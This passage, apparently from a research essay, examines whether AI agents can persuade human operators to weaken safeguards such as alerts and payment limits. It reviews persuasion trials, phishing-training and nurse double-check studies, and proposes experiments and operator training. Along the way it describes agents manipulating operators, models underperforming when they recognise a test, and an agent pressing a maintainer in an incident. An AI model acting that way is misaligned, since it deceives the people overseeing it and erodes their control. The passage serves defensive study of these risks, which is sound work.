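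Even the 7 points for petitions may not reflect a greater willingness to sign. The researchers offered each person a petition that matched their final opinion, and counted a signature only if the petition also supported the model's side. So persuading more people would raise that number even if people were no more willing to sign petitions than before.

Investing the money wasn't obviously a mistake either. In the British and American versions, participants could either keep an extra pound or dollar or invest it, in which case it might double, stay the same or halve. Anyone who thought a gain was more than half as likely as a loss would expect to profit.

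An operator's situation differs from these tasks in two further ways. The study's own screens presented the offer to sign, donate or invest after the conversation, whereas an operator gets the request from the agent itself. The researchers had also invented the campaign groups, so they barred participants from leaving the browser window to look them up. This protected the experiment but prevented independent verification, which operators can use and a test for operators needs to count.

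The study shows that counting manipulative phrases is a poor substitute for measuring what people do. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's responses contained a manipulative tactic when researchers had asked it to use such tactics, and 8.8% did when they hadn't. The two versions still had similar effects on most outcomes. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less success, but this doesn't prove that they backfire, because the model may have used them mainly with people who were already resisting.

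Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a smaller test of the same kind, which informed the model's release and involved 610 people in the UK. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro both did better than the cards on most measures, with no statistically significant difference between the two models. If the 421 people in the chatbot group were split evenly between the models, the test had only about an even chance of detecting a true gap of ten percentage points. The result is therefore consistent with Gemini 3 Pro being either no more persuasive than Gemini 2.5 Pro or noticeably more persuasive.

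### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion and Google started

OpenAI tracked persuasion in its first framework for severe risks, alongside cyberattacks, weapons and model autonomy. In one of its tests, a model tried to get another model to hand over money. In a second, it tried to get another model to say a codeword. Both tests have a clear outcome, but no person makes a decision in either.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) no longer tracks persuasion as a danger. The company now tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Severe means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI wrote that persuasion did not meet its criteria, but did not specify which ones, and that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025)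 says OpenAI instead relies on measures including limits on using its tools for political campaigning and investigations of misuse.

Fortune (2025) quoted one critic who called the change a mistake because models are becoming more persuasive. An unnamed safety researcher found the change reasonable, partly because persuasion is hard to evaluate before release. A researcher at RAND Europe told Fortune that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a wider social and regulatory issue. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) guessed in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that persuasion had failed the last criterion, but objected that persuasion might be impossible to stop or undo once it had begun.

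Google DeepMind (2025), by contrast, added harmful manipulation to the dangers it tracks that September. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets the threshold at a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings and could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm as a result. Google calls the threshold exploratory and expects it may change a lot.

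OpenAI has since partly returned to the subject in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet Californian and European rules. The framework lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk but sets no levels for it, and argues that monitoring after release is often a better response than testing beforehand.

That argument is reasonable for influence campaigns, OpenAI's main example. A campaign needs many messages, which gives investigators something to find and time to step in. But a small enabling action can take effect as soon as an operator clicks, inside a customer's own system, where the developer may see little of it. The worry about measurement is also weaker for these actions, because researchers can easily record whether an alert is on or off, while they may struggle to say how much a chatbot changed somebody's politics.

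Neither Google's nor OpenAI's manipulation category really covers an agent that talks its own operator into muting an alert. Google files manipulation under misuse, which means people using a model to harm others. Its separate level for misaligned models concerns stealth and awareness of their surroundings. In one stealth test, an agent tries to break rules without being caught by a system that makes occasional checks, rather than trying to persuade a person to relax them. OpenAI's framework mentions "successful social engineering attacks" as part of an ability to act alone over long periods, which OpenAI studies but does not yet track.

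The UK's AISI defines influence in a way that fits operators better. In the talk *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, Gausen says a system influences someone when it gets them to do, believe or feel something they otherwise wouldn't have. Gausen studies this because a person who goes along with a system can enable other dangers, including model theft and loss of control.

AISI has run trials with nearly 100,000 people. In the largest, with 77,000 people, frontier models shifted people's views by 12 to 16 percentage points. In another, 16,000 people played a game in which they had an incentive to keep information from their conversation partner if it was an AI. Gausen calls AI systems superhuman at extracting this information. In a third trial, 3,500 people talked with AI systems over a month, and they sought more companionship from the systems while enjoying it less.

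The table sets these outcomes beside what an operator does.

| Test | What counts as success | Main difference from a small enabling action |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's persuasion trial | A person's views shift | Nobody has to do anything |
| OpenAI's money and codeword tests | Another model pays or says a word | No person takes part |
| Akbulut and colleagues | A person signs, donates or invests | The model doesn't make the request |
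| AISI's secrecy game | A person reveals a secret | Keeping the secret is part of a game |
| Herdağdelen and colleagues' trial | An analyst picks the agent's preferred option | Both options are acceptable |
| Hidden Agenda | A person clicks, emails or runs code | The person isn't responsible for a system |
| Anthropic's approval study | A tester approves a dangerous command | Nobody argues for the command |

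Hidden Agenda and Anthropic's study come closest to testing whether a model can persuade people to give up a safeguard. In Hidden Agenda, a model argues for an action that doesn't involve a safeguard, while people in Anthropic's study give one up without hearing an argument for doing so.

### A day's work with pretend permissions

A better test would put people in charge of an agent and let it ask them to weaken a safeguard that protects nothing real. A study could hire people for a day to supervise an agent that handles travel insurance claims, with an invented office, customers and money. The agent could pay claims of up to £200, and the participant could raise that limit on a settings page.

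The researchers need a rule that makes clear what participants should do. The staff handbook could say that a supervisor may open extra claim files for the agent, but must telephone the finance desk before raising the payment limit. The handbook would give the number, and a researcher would answer the call. Without such a rule, a participant who raises the limit may be using good judgement. Participants should also earn a bonus for finishing claims and lose part of it for breaking the rule, so that they feel pressure both to get work done and to follow the rules, as operators do.

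Researchers need a pilot study to choose the safeguard. If 86% of people grant a request without any explanation, even a perfectly persuasive model can add only 14 percentage points, so a dangerous model will look much like a harmless one. There is more room to see a difference if between a fifth and a half of people would make the change without an explanation.

During the day, participants answer dozens of ordinary requests, most of which they should grant. In the afternoon, they receive one request to raise the limit without approval. A few earlier requests also concern the limit, and the finance desk confirms those when participants call. The earlier requests show whether participants protect the limit by checking or by refusing everything. Without them, someone who refused everything would get a perfect result, even though doing so would be useless in an office.

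The researchers then assign people at random to one of five groups. The compliance rates in the table are invented examples to show how to read the results.

| Group | Raised the limit |
|---|---|
| Nobody asks, but the setting is there to change | 3% |
| A standard prompt asks, with no explanation | 30% |
| A hired person asks by chat, posing as a colleague | 41% |
| The agent asks because some claims exceed its limit | 42% |
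| The agent asks, with secret instructions to get the limit raised | 45% |

On these figures, a plain prompt adds 27 percentage points to the share of people who act unprompted. An honest explanation adds 12 more, and a hidden aim adds another 3. Most people who complied would have done so for a plain prompt or an honest agent, so the 45% figure alone could overstate the model's skill at manipulation. The human requester is a useful comparison because organisations already have some experience of dealing with human fraudsters.

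The requests must come at the same time of day and have the same effect for these comparisons to be fair. Every group should also have the same oversized claims waiting. Otherwise the honest agent would have a better reason for its request than the secretive one, and the researchers couldn't separate the effect of the hidden aim from the effect of the better reason.

A difference of 3 points is also hard to detect. With 400 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference is about 7 points either way, so the hidden aim might have no effect. An 80% chance of detecting a true 3-point difference would require about 4,300 people per group. Detecting the gap between 30% and 45% with the same chance would require only about 160 per group.

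The experiment should record whether the limit went up, whether the participant called the finance desk, what they did after the call, and whether anyone who refused reported the request. A check shouldn't count as successful resistance by itself, since some of the tax agency's employees looked up the caller and complied anyway. Reports matter because if two models each persuade 30 people in 100, but 40 people report the first and only 5 report the second, the second is far more dangerous.

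Afterwards, the researchers have to explain the deception. Akbulut and colleagues used a video, written information and a quiz to make sure participants had understood it. In the claims office study, researchers should tell participants the same day that the money was imaginary, that the agent was following instructions, and that no future employer will learn what they did. Researchers should also ask who suspected a test, but keep those people in the main results, because dropping them would remove the most alert participants and push the compliance rate up.

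Herdağdelen and colleagues' trial suggests that the debriefing is a poor way to find out why people complied. The differences between the groups are better evidence.

Some of this testing would be easy to begin. King (2026) writes in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that DeepMind has published everything needed to rerun its studies and plans to examine how agents' abilities affect manipulation. King also warns that behaviour in a controlled study doesn't necessarily predict behaviour outside it. The claims office would reduce that problem but not remove it, because people hired for a day don't have a career or colleagues to think about.

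### What a model can do and what it tends to do

The group with secret instructions measures capability. A model that refuses to manipulate anyone will score badly even if it could be very persuasive, which is why OpenAI tests for other dangers with versions of its models that almost never refuse. A model might also hold back on purpose if it recognises that it is being tested.

Testing propensity requires a different experiment, in which nobody tells the agent to want the higher limit. The researchers give it claims it can't pay and watch what it does. It might leave them for a person, ask openly for a higher limit, or invent a reason to raise it. If the participant refuses, the agent might accept that or keep pressing, as the agent did in the 2026 maintainer incident. DeepMind's milder condition only partly resembled this experiment, because the researchers still gave the model a side to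 argue for and hid that goal from the participants.

Estimating how often a model will get a safeguard weakened requires both its attempt rate and its success rate. Suppose an agent tries to get a safeguard weakened dishonestly in one task out of 1,000, and succeeds in 40% of those attempts. That is one success per 2,500 tasks, so a company that runs 10,000 tasks a week can expect four successes a week. Halving either rate halves the expected successes, so a developer can reduce them by training the model to try less often, even if it remains just as persuasive.

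Language models that simulate participants are useful for the propensity experiment because they are cheap and can't be upset, but using them changes the behaviour under study. In DeepMind's conversations with simulated people, 64.5% of the model's responses contained manipulative tactics when researchers asked for them and 22.3% when they didn't. Both figures are more than double those from conversations with real people. The model that counted the tactics also made errors. It was right on about 95% of clear examples but agreed with human raters on only 57% of a set weighted towards difficult ones.

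Simulated people are much less useful for estimating compliance. In *Detecting Malicious AI Agents Through Simulated Interactions* (Pi, Becker and Bettison, 2025), simulated users accepted a malicious assistant's advice in 15% of scenarios at first and in 36% when the conversation ran for one more exchange. Longer conversations may well work better on people too, but there are no results from people to check either figure against. Simulated supervisors also don't face real time pressure, such as having to leave work to catch a train. Gausen prefers randomised trials with people because automated tests show what a model says, while its effect depends on who is listening.

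### What a run of refusals proves

If all 300 participants who get the request refuse it, the true compliance rate could still be as high as about 1% at the usual 95% confidence level. At a rate of 1%, the chance of 300 refusals would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

A developer who wants to make a stronger claim needs many more people. Showing with 99% confidence that the rate is below 0.1% takes 4,603 people, all of whom refuse, because that is the smallest n for which 0.999ⁿ is below 0.01. If one person complies, the study needs about 6,600 people. A study this large is feasible, since DeepMind recruited more than 10,000 people for its own.

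If thirty people each refuse ten requests, the 300 refusals aren't independent trials, because a cautious person tends to refuse all ten. If the correlation between one person's answers is 0.3, the 300 refusals provide about as much information as 81 independent ones, and the upper limit on the compliance rate rises from 1% to about 3.6%.

Such a limit holds only for the people, the model and the kinds of request in the test. Akbulut and colleagues compared outcomes in India with those in the UK and the US, and found significant differences in 22 of 24 comparisons. A new model should be tested separately, and an old model should be tested again after further training, because AISI found that extra training could make small, openly available models as persuasive as frontier ones.

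Approval rates near zero are also a strange target for requests that look routine, because so many people grant those without any persuasion. They make more sense for a few drastic steps, such as giving an agent access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). For everyday permissions, it is more useful to measure how much a model's persuasion raises the approval rate compared with the request alone.

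### How small chances add up

An agent's chance of succeeding at least once grows with each request, as it did with the login requests at Uber. If each request has a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 independent requests succeeds is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. This makes the study with 300 refusals less reassuring, because a true rate of 1% would fit its results, and at that rate 100 independent requests would succeed at least once 63% of the time. At a rate of 0.1%, the chance is about 10% for 100 requests and 63% for 1,000.

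Real requests are seldom independent, because some operators are always careful and others hardly ever are. The same average of 2% can come from very different mixtures of people. The table shows the results when an agent makes all 100 requests to one randomly chosen operator.

| How the average of 2% comes about | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| Every operator grants 2% of requests, independently | 87% |
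| Half grant 4%, the rest none | 49% |
| One in ten grants 20%, the rest none | 10% |
| One in fifty grants everything, the rest nothing | 2% |

When the risk is concentrated in fewer people, an agent gains less by asking the same person again. But if it sends one request to each of 100 operators chosen at random from a large workforce, its chance of success is 87% in every row, because it is likely to reach a careless operator. A company can limit this by deciding in advance who may answer an agent's requests, so that the agent can't keep looking for someone who will agree. It should choose those people carefully, because in the last row one careless person is enough for the agent to get whatever it asks for.

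Operators can also share a weakness, because they may all use the same tool, have the same deadline and read the same convincing explanation from the same model. If that explanation works on either everyone or no one, asking 100 people gives the agent hardly any better chance of persuading someone than asking one. But the average success rate hides the danger that the explanation could persuade operators throughout the company at once.

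A refusal can also end the series of requests if the operator reports it. Suppose each request has a 2% chance of success, and operators report one refusal in ten to a security team that then cuts off the agent. The chance that the agent ever succeeds is 0.02 ÷ (0.02 + 0.098), or about 17%, even if nothing else limits how many requests it makes. If operators report three refusals in ten, that chance falls to about 6%, even though each request is still as likely to succeed.

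## Training staff to refuse or check a request

A company can stop an agent early if operators report the requests they refuse, so it has good reason to train them to refuse and report. There seem to be no trials of such training with operators of AI agents. The closest evidence comes from training against phishing, in which attackers send deceptive emails to get people to click a link or give up a password. Many companies send their staff fake phishing emails and show a training page to anyone who clicks.

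### The San Diego trial

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, analyses an eight-month randomised trial of this method at UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre. The centre randomly divided 19,789 employees into five groups of roughly 3,950 and sent each employee about one test email a month between January and October 2023. People in the control group who clicked the link saw an error message that didn't mention phishing. Those who clicked in the other four groups saw, depending on their group, a page of general advice, a general question-and-answer exercise, a page of advice about the email they had just clicked, or an exercise about that email.

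The centre used ten lures, which are stories that give people a reason to click. The table shows how many people clicked on each, with a simple average for the four trained groups.

| Lure | Control group | Trained groups |
|---|---|---|
| Suspended Outlook account | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| Problem with a login | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| Enrolment for benefits | 9.0% | 6.8% |
| Shared document | 9.6% | 6.8% |
| Medical file on OneDrive | 9.9% | 9.1% |
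| Document to sign | 11.1% | 10.0% |
| Building evacuation plan | 11.7% | 8.6% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 18.3% |
| Change to the dress code | 30.0% | 27.1% |
| Change to the vacation policy | 31.0% | 30.8% |

On average, the trained groups made about 17 fewer clicks per 1,000 emails, a small but statistically significant difference. The vacation email drew about 290 more clicks per 1,000 than the one about a suspended account.

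Employees were wary of messages about accounts and passwords, the classic subjects of phishing, and much less wary of ordinary office news. A request for a small enabling action is more like office news. Training operators to look for alarming or badly written messages would therefore not prepare them for such requests.

In the first month 9.7% of employees clicked, and by the eighth month 56% had done so at least once. Because the method trains only people who have just clicked, it missed most of those who would click later. Those it did reach paid little attention, ending more than half of the training sessions within 10 seconds and finishing only 24%. A separate mandatory annual course didn't seem to help either. Employees who had taken it in the past month clicked about as often as those overdue for it.

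The trial counted a click as a failure and didn't record whether the person would then have entered a password. It also didn't study whether training led people to report more emails, which could matter more to an organisation than 17 clicks.

### Did finishing the exercise help?

The result for interactive exercises looks more promising. Among people given these exercises, those who had finished at least one were 19% less likely to click on a later email than those who had finished none. If the exercises caused that difference, getting everyone to finish one might cut a click rate of 10% to about 8%.

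But the centre chose at random only who would be offered the exercise. Staff chose whether to finish it, and people who answer every question may also read emails more carefully. Suppose half the staff are careful and click on 8% of lures, while the other half are hurried and click on 12%. Suppose also that the exercise teaches them nothing, and that 40% of the careful staff finish it but only 5% of the hurried staff do. The finishers would then click on 8.4% of later lures and the others on 10.5%, so the exercise would appear to reduce clicking by 19%.

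Ho and colleagues give a reason to think the exercise did teach something. Careful people should also have been more likely to finish a page of plain advice, yet those who finished it clicked no less often afterwards than those who didn't. This argument is reasonable but not decisive, because finishing the advice page only meant reaching the bottom and pressing a button, while finishing the exercise meant answering every question. The exercise therefore probably separated careful people from hurried ones more sharply.

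In the randomised comparison, the interactive groups clicked on 12.0% of lures and the plain-advice groups on 12.1%. But so few people finished the interactive exercise that even a real 19% benefit to them would hardly change the group average, so the comparison can't show whether finishing helps. A better test would choose at random which employees have to finish.

### Why other studies disagree

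An earlier trial found that trained employees acted dangerously more often than untrained ones. In *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021) followed 14,733 employees of a large company for 15 months and sent each of them eight test emails. Half of the employees saw a training page if they did something dangerous, such as entering a password. That half acted dangerously on 4.6% of the emails (2,730 times), compared with 3.7% (2,155 times) for the untrained half.

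The training page may have made people feel protected. In a questionnaire afterwards, 43% of those who remembered the page said seeing it made them feel safe, and 40% thought the company was protecting them from bad emails. But only 151 of the 1,000 recipients completed the questionnaire, so this explanation is tentative.

A later trial by some of the same researchers found a benefit that did not depend on the lesson. In *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024) sent 4,554 employees three test emails over six weeks. Some of those who failed a test saw a training page. Others received an email the next morning, copied to their manager, warning that a second failure would mean compulsory training. The control group received no follow-up.

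| What people saw after failing | People who failed | Clicked on all three emails | Gave up a password all three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 127 | 15.0% | 7.9% |
| Training page | 151 | 12.6% | 0.7% |
| Warning email | 136 | 6.6% | 1.5% |

The warning email didn't explain how to recognise phishing, but it worked at least as well as the training page. Lain and colleagues conclude that training helps by reminding people of the threat of phishing. That is plausible, but the email also contained a threat and signalled the manager's attention, so the trial can't show whether the reminder or one of these mattered. The password figures are also based on only ten people in the control group, one in the training group and two in the warning group.

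Timing could explain why the two trials disagree. The later trial sent emails as little as two weeks apart, when a reminder would still be fresh, while the earlier one sent eight over more than a year. The warning at Twente also seemed to wear off within weeks. Sending the same reminder more often may not help, because Bullée's article for CREST reports that merely repeating a message doesn't work.

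There is only weak evidence that compulsory training helps when people close training pages at once. In the 2024 trial, forcing people who had failed twice to take the training brought no significant improvement. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) addresses the right question, covering over 1,300 employees across 12 months, with mandatory training for those who fell for a test. But if everyone who fails gets the training, nobody can tell how they would have done without it.

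Most people who click on one test email don't click on the next anyway. Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, analysed 17 test campaigns among 19,341 university staff. Of those who had clicked on one email, 20% clicked on the next. A training company could therefore truthfully advertise that 80% of the people it trained didn't repeat their mistake, even if the training had no effect.

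Staff who had clicked on the previous email were 11 percentage points more likely to click on the next one than staff who hadn't, who clicked 9% of the time. Hydari and colleagues attribute most of this gap to lasting differences between people. Clicking and then seeing the training page raised the chance of another click by somewhere between 1.4 and 7.1 points. Pages that urged people to report suspicious emails were associated with less repeat clicking, but each campaign had its own page, so the emails themselves could also explain this.

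Studies also disagree because they measure different outcomes. *Assessing the effect of cybersecurity training on end-users* (Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg, 2024) combined 69 studies. Training improved knowledge and attitudes by about one standard deviation, a large effect. The estimated effect on behaviour was about a third as large, and its confidence interval included zero.

Laboratory studies tend to find larger benefits, partly because their volunteers pay attention. Ho and colleagues mention one in which people spent 15 minutes on the training, whereas at San Diego half the sessions with each of the four versions lasted 10 seconds or less. Laboratory studies can show what people learn when they try, but they don't tell an employer how staff will act on a busy day.

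Training may still work. Bullee and Junger (2020), in *How effective are social engineering interventions?*, combined 37 results from 19 experiments and found that some interventions were highly effective and others useless. Training worked better when it was intensive and when it covered a narrow subject. An AI team might manage both, since it has few operators and they can change only a limited number of safeguards.

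### What a second approver adds

Hospitals are a good source of evidence on second approvers because they have long asked a second nurse to check certain medicines before a patient receives them. In *Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, a randomised trial from 2026, 82 nurses worked through simulated shifts with planted medication errors. Nurses checking alone caught 66.3% of the errors, while pairs in which each nurse checked separately caught 77.7%.

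If the two nurses had missed errors independently, both would have missed about 11% of them (0.337²), and the pairs would have caught about 89%. The second check therefore delivered about half of the improvement expected from independent checks. Some errors are probably hard for everyone to see, and some nurses seem to have relied on their partner.

Working in pairs helped only the experienced nurses, whose detection rate rose from 63.2% alone to 82.5% in pairs. Among nurses with less than five years' experience, the rate was 73.0% alone and 67.0% in pairs, a difference that could be due to chance. These less experienced nurses also caught fewer errors as the first of two checkers than when they worked alone. If a company pairs two junior operators, each may check less carefully than they would alone.

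Real wards seldom achieve even this much independence. *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020) reports that observers in a children's hospital watched nurses give 3,563 doses that required a double check, and only 36 of the checks (1.0%) were independent. In 92.5% of cases, one nurse had told the other something that could influence the answer. The required checks were not significantly associated with fewer errors. An operator who forwards a request to a colleague with the agent's summary and the words "looks fine to me" is asking for the same kind of check.

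Nurses in that hospital also double-checked 416 doses voluntarily, and errors were less common in those doses. They may have paid more attention because they had chosen to check, or they may have chosen doses that were easier to get right.

Reviews have found limited evidence that double-checking reduces medication errors in hospitals. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* found only 13 relevant studies, ten of them observational. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* that just one of the three good-quality studies in that review linked double-checking to a significant benefit. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices accepts in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them* that good studies are lacking, but still supports double checks if hospitals use them selectively.

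The time that double checks take is a good reason to use them selectively. In the children's hospital, they took 107 hours per 1,000 doses. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites a classic comparison that found 2.98 errors per 1,000 medicines with single checks and 2.12 with double checks. Together these figures suggest roughly 120 hours of checking for each error prevented, although the two studies took place in different hospitals and counted errors differently. Companies might spend that long to prevent an agent from deleting the customer records, but few would do so to prevent it from reading the wrong folder.

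Zhao and colleagues found that nurses skip checks when they are busy, when no second nurse is free or when the risk seems low. The last reason is a particular problem for small enabling actions, which by definition seem low-risk. A second approver also needs to have nothing to gain from saying yes. If Marta's company had asked the operations team to approve muting the alert, the people complaining about the noise would have made the decision.

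### Rules that apply without suspicion

A rule such as "check anything unusual" works only if the operator finds the request unusual. A rule based on what the request would change avoids this problem. For example, it could require operators to verify every request to mute an alert, even routine ones, by checking the settings or asking the person responsible for them rather than the agent.

Companies can go further and make some changes impossible on the requester's word alone, as Clorox's help desk could have done with password resets. Ho and colleagues recommend such technical measures, including password managers that fill in a password only on the correct website. Even if a fake page completely fools an employee, the password manager won't fill in the password, so the employee has to type it by hand. The equivalent for an agent is a payment limit that can't be changed until a second person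 approves the change in a system the agent can't reach.

Some of the tax agency's employees complied even after a failed check, so a rule requiring checks must also cover what to do when one fails. Someone must also be able to override a technical block in an emergency, and an agent can ask that person to do so.

Labeling a request with a warning takes less effort than training staff. In their 15-month trial, Lain and colleagues added a short warning to the test emails of a third of the participants, a detailed one for another third and none for the rest. People without a warning did something dangerous 2,994 times, compared with 998 for the short version and 893 for the detailed one. The warnings thus reduced dangerous actions by about two thirds, whereas the training at San Diego reduced clicks by about a tenth on average.

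A label would probably help less in practice, because only test emails carried the warnings. People never saw a warning on a harmless message, so they had no reason to start ignoring them. A system that labels an agent's requests should therefore reserve the label for the few actions that weaken a safeguard.

Operators also need protection when they refuse. Zhao and colleagues mention that junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior colleague's work. An operator may similarly hesitate to delay a project that a manager wants finished. The company can promise not to penalize anyone whose check causes a delay, but there is little evidence on how much this would help.

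The promise should also cover people who report their own mistakes. In the 15-month trial, 6% of the untrained participants who did something dangerous reported the email immediately afterwards. An operator who reports a mistake that quickly may give the company time to withdraw a permission before the agent uses it. Threats like the one in the 2024 trial might reduce mistakes but also discourage people from admitting them, and the trial didn't measure that second effect.

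### A programme for operators

A company could start by listing every action that weakens a safeguard, along with something the operator must find out before taking it. For Marta's team, the list might look like this:

| Action | What the operator finds out first |
|---|---|
| Giving the agent access to another folder | Which programs read the files in it |
| Allowing a command without further prompts | What else that command can run or change |
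| Muting an alert | Who would notice a bad change without it |
| Resetting a login | Whether its owner asked, confirmed on a known number |
| Running a command the agent isn't allowed to run | Which safeguard stopped the agent |

Marta would have learned from the first line that the pricing program acts on the shared settings, and from the second that an exception for that program also covered whatever those settings made it do. She could have learned both without suspecting the agent.

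Operators then need to rehearse with realistic requests, most of which they should grant. Trainers could mix a few requests from the list with ordinary ones and ask operators to carry out the check instead of describing it. The reasons given for the requests should vary between sessions, because operators may otherwise learn to recognise a particular story. Hydari and colleagues found that people who had clicked on one phishing email were more likely to click again when the next email used similar cues.

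The rehearsal should record how people reach their answers, because they can get most of them right while skipping most of the checking procedure. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, health workers practised giving a drug in a room with planted hazards. They identified or avoided a median of six of the eight hazards but carried out a median of only one of the seven steps in the double check.

Between rehearsals, the company can occasionally plant a test request in normal work. The request should look real but change nothing if the operator approves it, as in Anthropic's study. Staff should know that such tests happen, but not when, and should learn the result the same day. The company should explain the result carefully, because some employees in the 2024 trial thought the test was a real attack and the training page meant the company had stopped it.

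Reporting deserves as much attention as refusal. In the 15-month trial, people who used computers throughout their work reported 22% of the test emails. If 12 such people receive the same email and act independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.78¹², or about 95%. An approval prompt usually reaches only one operator, so the chance stays at 22%. A company can regain some of the advantage of having several people check by copying requests for listed actions to a channel that the whole team sees.

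Reports also have to be easy to make and worth making. Employees in the trial used a button in their email program and kept reporting at a steady rate for 15 months. Those who learned that they had correctly reported a malicious email went on to report more. About a third of the reports were wrong, or a fifth if spam counts as a correct report. But an automatic filter dealt with most of them, leaving the IT department only about 1.5 a day.

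### What caution costs

Training people to refuse more often will also make them refuse more legitimate requests. Suppose a company's operators receive 200 requests for listed actions each month, one of which is unsafe. After training, they refuse the unsafe request 60% of the time instead of 40%, and refuse 10% of the legitimate ones instead of 5%. Every five months, the company stops one more unsafe request and turns down about 50 more legitimate ones. That may be worthwhile if an unsafe request could shut the business and a refusal takes ten minutes to resolve, but it would not be if each refusal loses a day's work. The programme should therefore teach people to check before they refuse, and should count how many legitimate requests they turn down.

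Tests can also cause confusion and resentment. The company in the 15-month trial cancelled one test email, which impersonated its chief executive, after it caused confusion. Employees interviewed for the 2024 trial were mostly positive about being tested, but they had volunteered for the interviews and were used to the practice. The San Diego lures suggest that messages about vacation work very well on staff, but a company might still avoid them because people who feel tricked about their holidays may be less willing to report a real problem.

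Good results on these tests can also do harm. Managers who see that operators refused the last ten planted requests may grant an agent wider permissions, although ten refusals are consistent with operators complying with as many as 26% of such requests. Operators may also come to treat any odd request as a harmless test, an assumption similar to the one Mythos 5 made about the maintainer it attacked.

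### What a small team can measure

Suppose an AI company wants to know whether an exercise reduces compliance with unsafe requests from 10% to 8%, about the size of the uncertain benefit at San Diego. It gives the exercise to a random half of its operators and later sends each operator one test request. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people it needs in each group is

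n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.08 × 0.92) ÷ 0.02² ≈ 3,200.

That is 6,400 operators in all, far more than most AI teams have. Sending more requests to fewer people wouldn't solve this. With twenty people in each group, each person would have to answer 160 test requests. Their answers wouldn't be independent, and they would soon realize they were being tested.

If each person receives one request, 20 people per group is enough to detect only a huge change, such as a fall from 50% to 10%. A test of that size could easily miss a smaller improvement, so a finding of "no significant difference" would be very weak evidence that the training doesn't work. *Medication safety in acute care in Australia* describes a hospital that compared single with double checks using four reported errors from one period and five from the other, which was too few to rule out either a large benefit or a large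 harm.

Comparing the whole team before and after training can mislead badly, because the choice of request may matter far more than the training, as the choice of lure did at San Diego. A team that makes this comparison should give half its members request A before the training and request B afterwards, and the other half the reverse. Differences between the two requests then largely cancel out, though the team still can't separate the training's effect from that of anything else that changed in the meantime.

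A small team can learn more from things it can count completely, such as how many of the actions on its list one person can take on an agent's word alone. For Marta, it was three out of three. If the company changes its systems to bring that number to zero, it doesn't need a significance test to know that something has improved. The team can also try to mute the alert without the second approval, and a single success proves that the block doesn't work.

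The team can also examine its own records of every standing permission granted in the past three months to see how many had a recorded check, who made each check and whether anyone has since withdrawn the permission. This covers all the real decisions, so there is no sampling error. But a recorded check may be as empty as most of those in the children's hospital. Asking a few operators to repeat a check while someone watches would show how reliable the records are.

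A team of 12 can still use planted requests to find faults. If even one operator spots a bad request but doesn't know where to report it, that is enough reason to fix the reporting route. The team can also measure the time from the request to the first report, and from that report to when someone withdraws the agent's access. The pricing program at Marta's company runs every night, so a team that takes two days to report the request and withdraw access would let through two nights of wrong prices.
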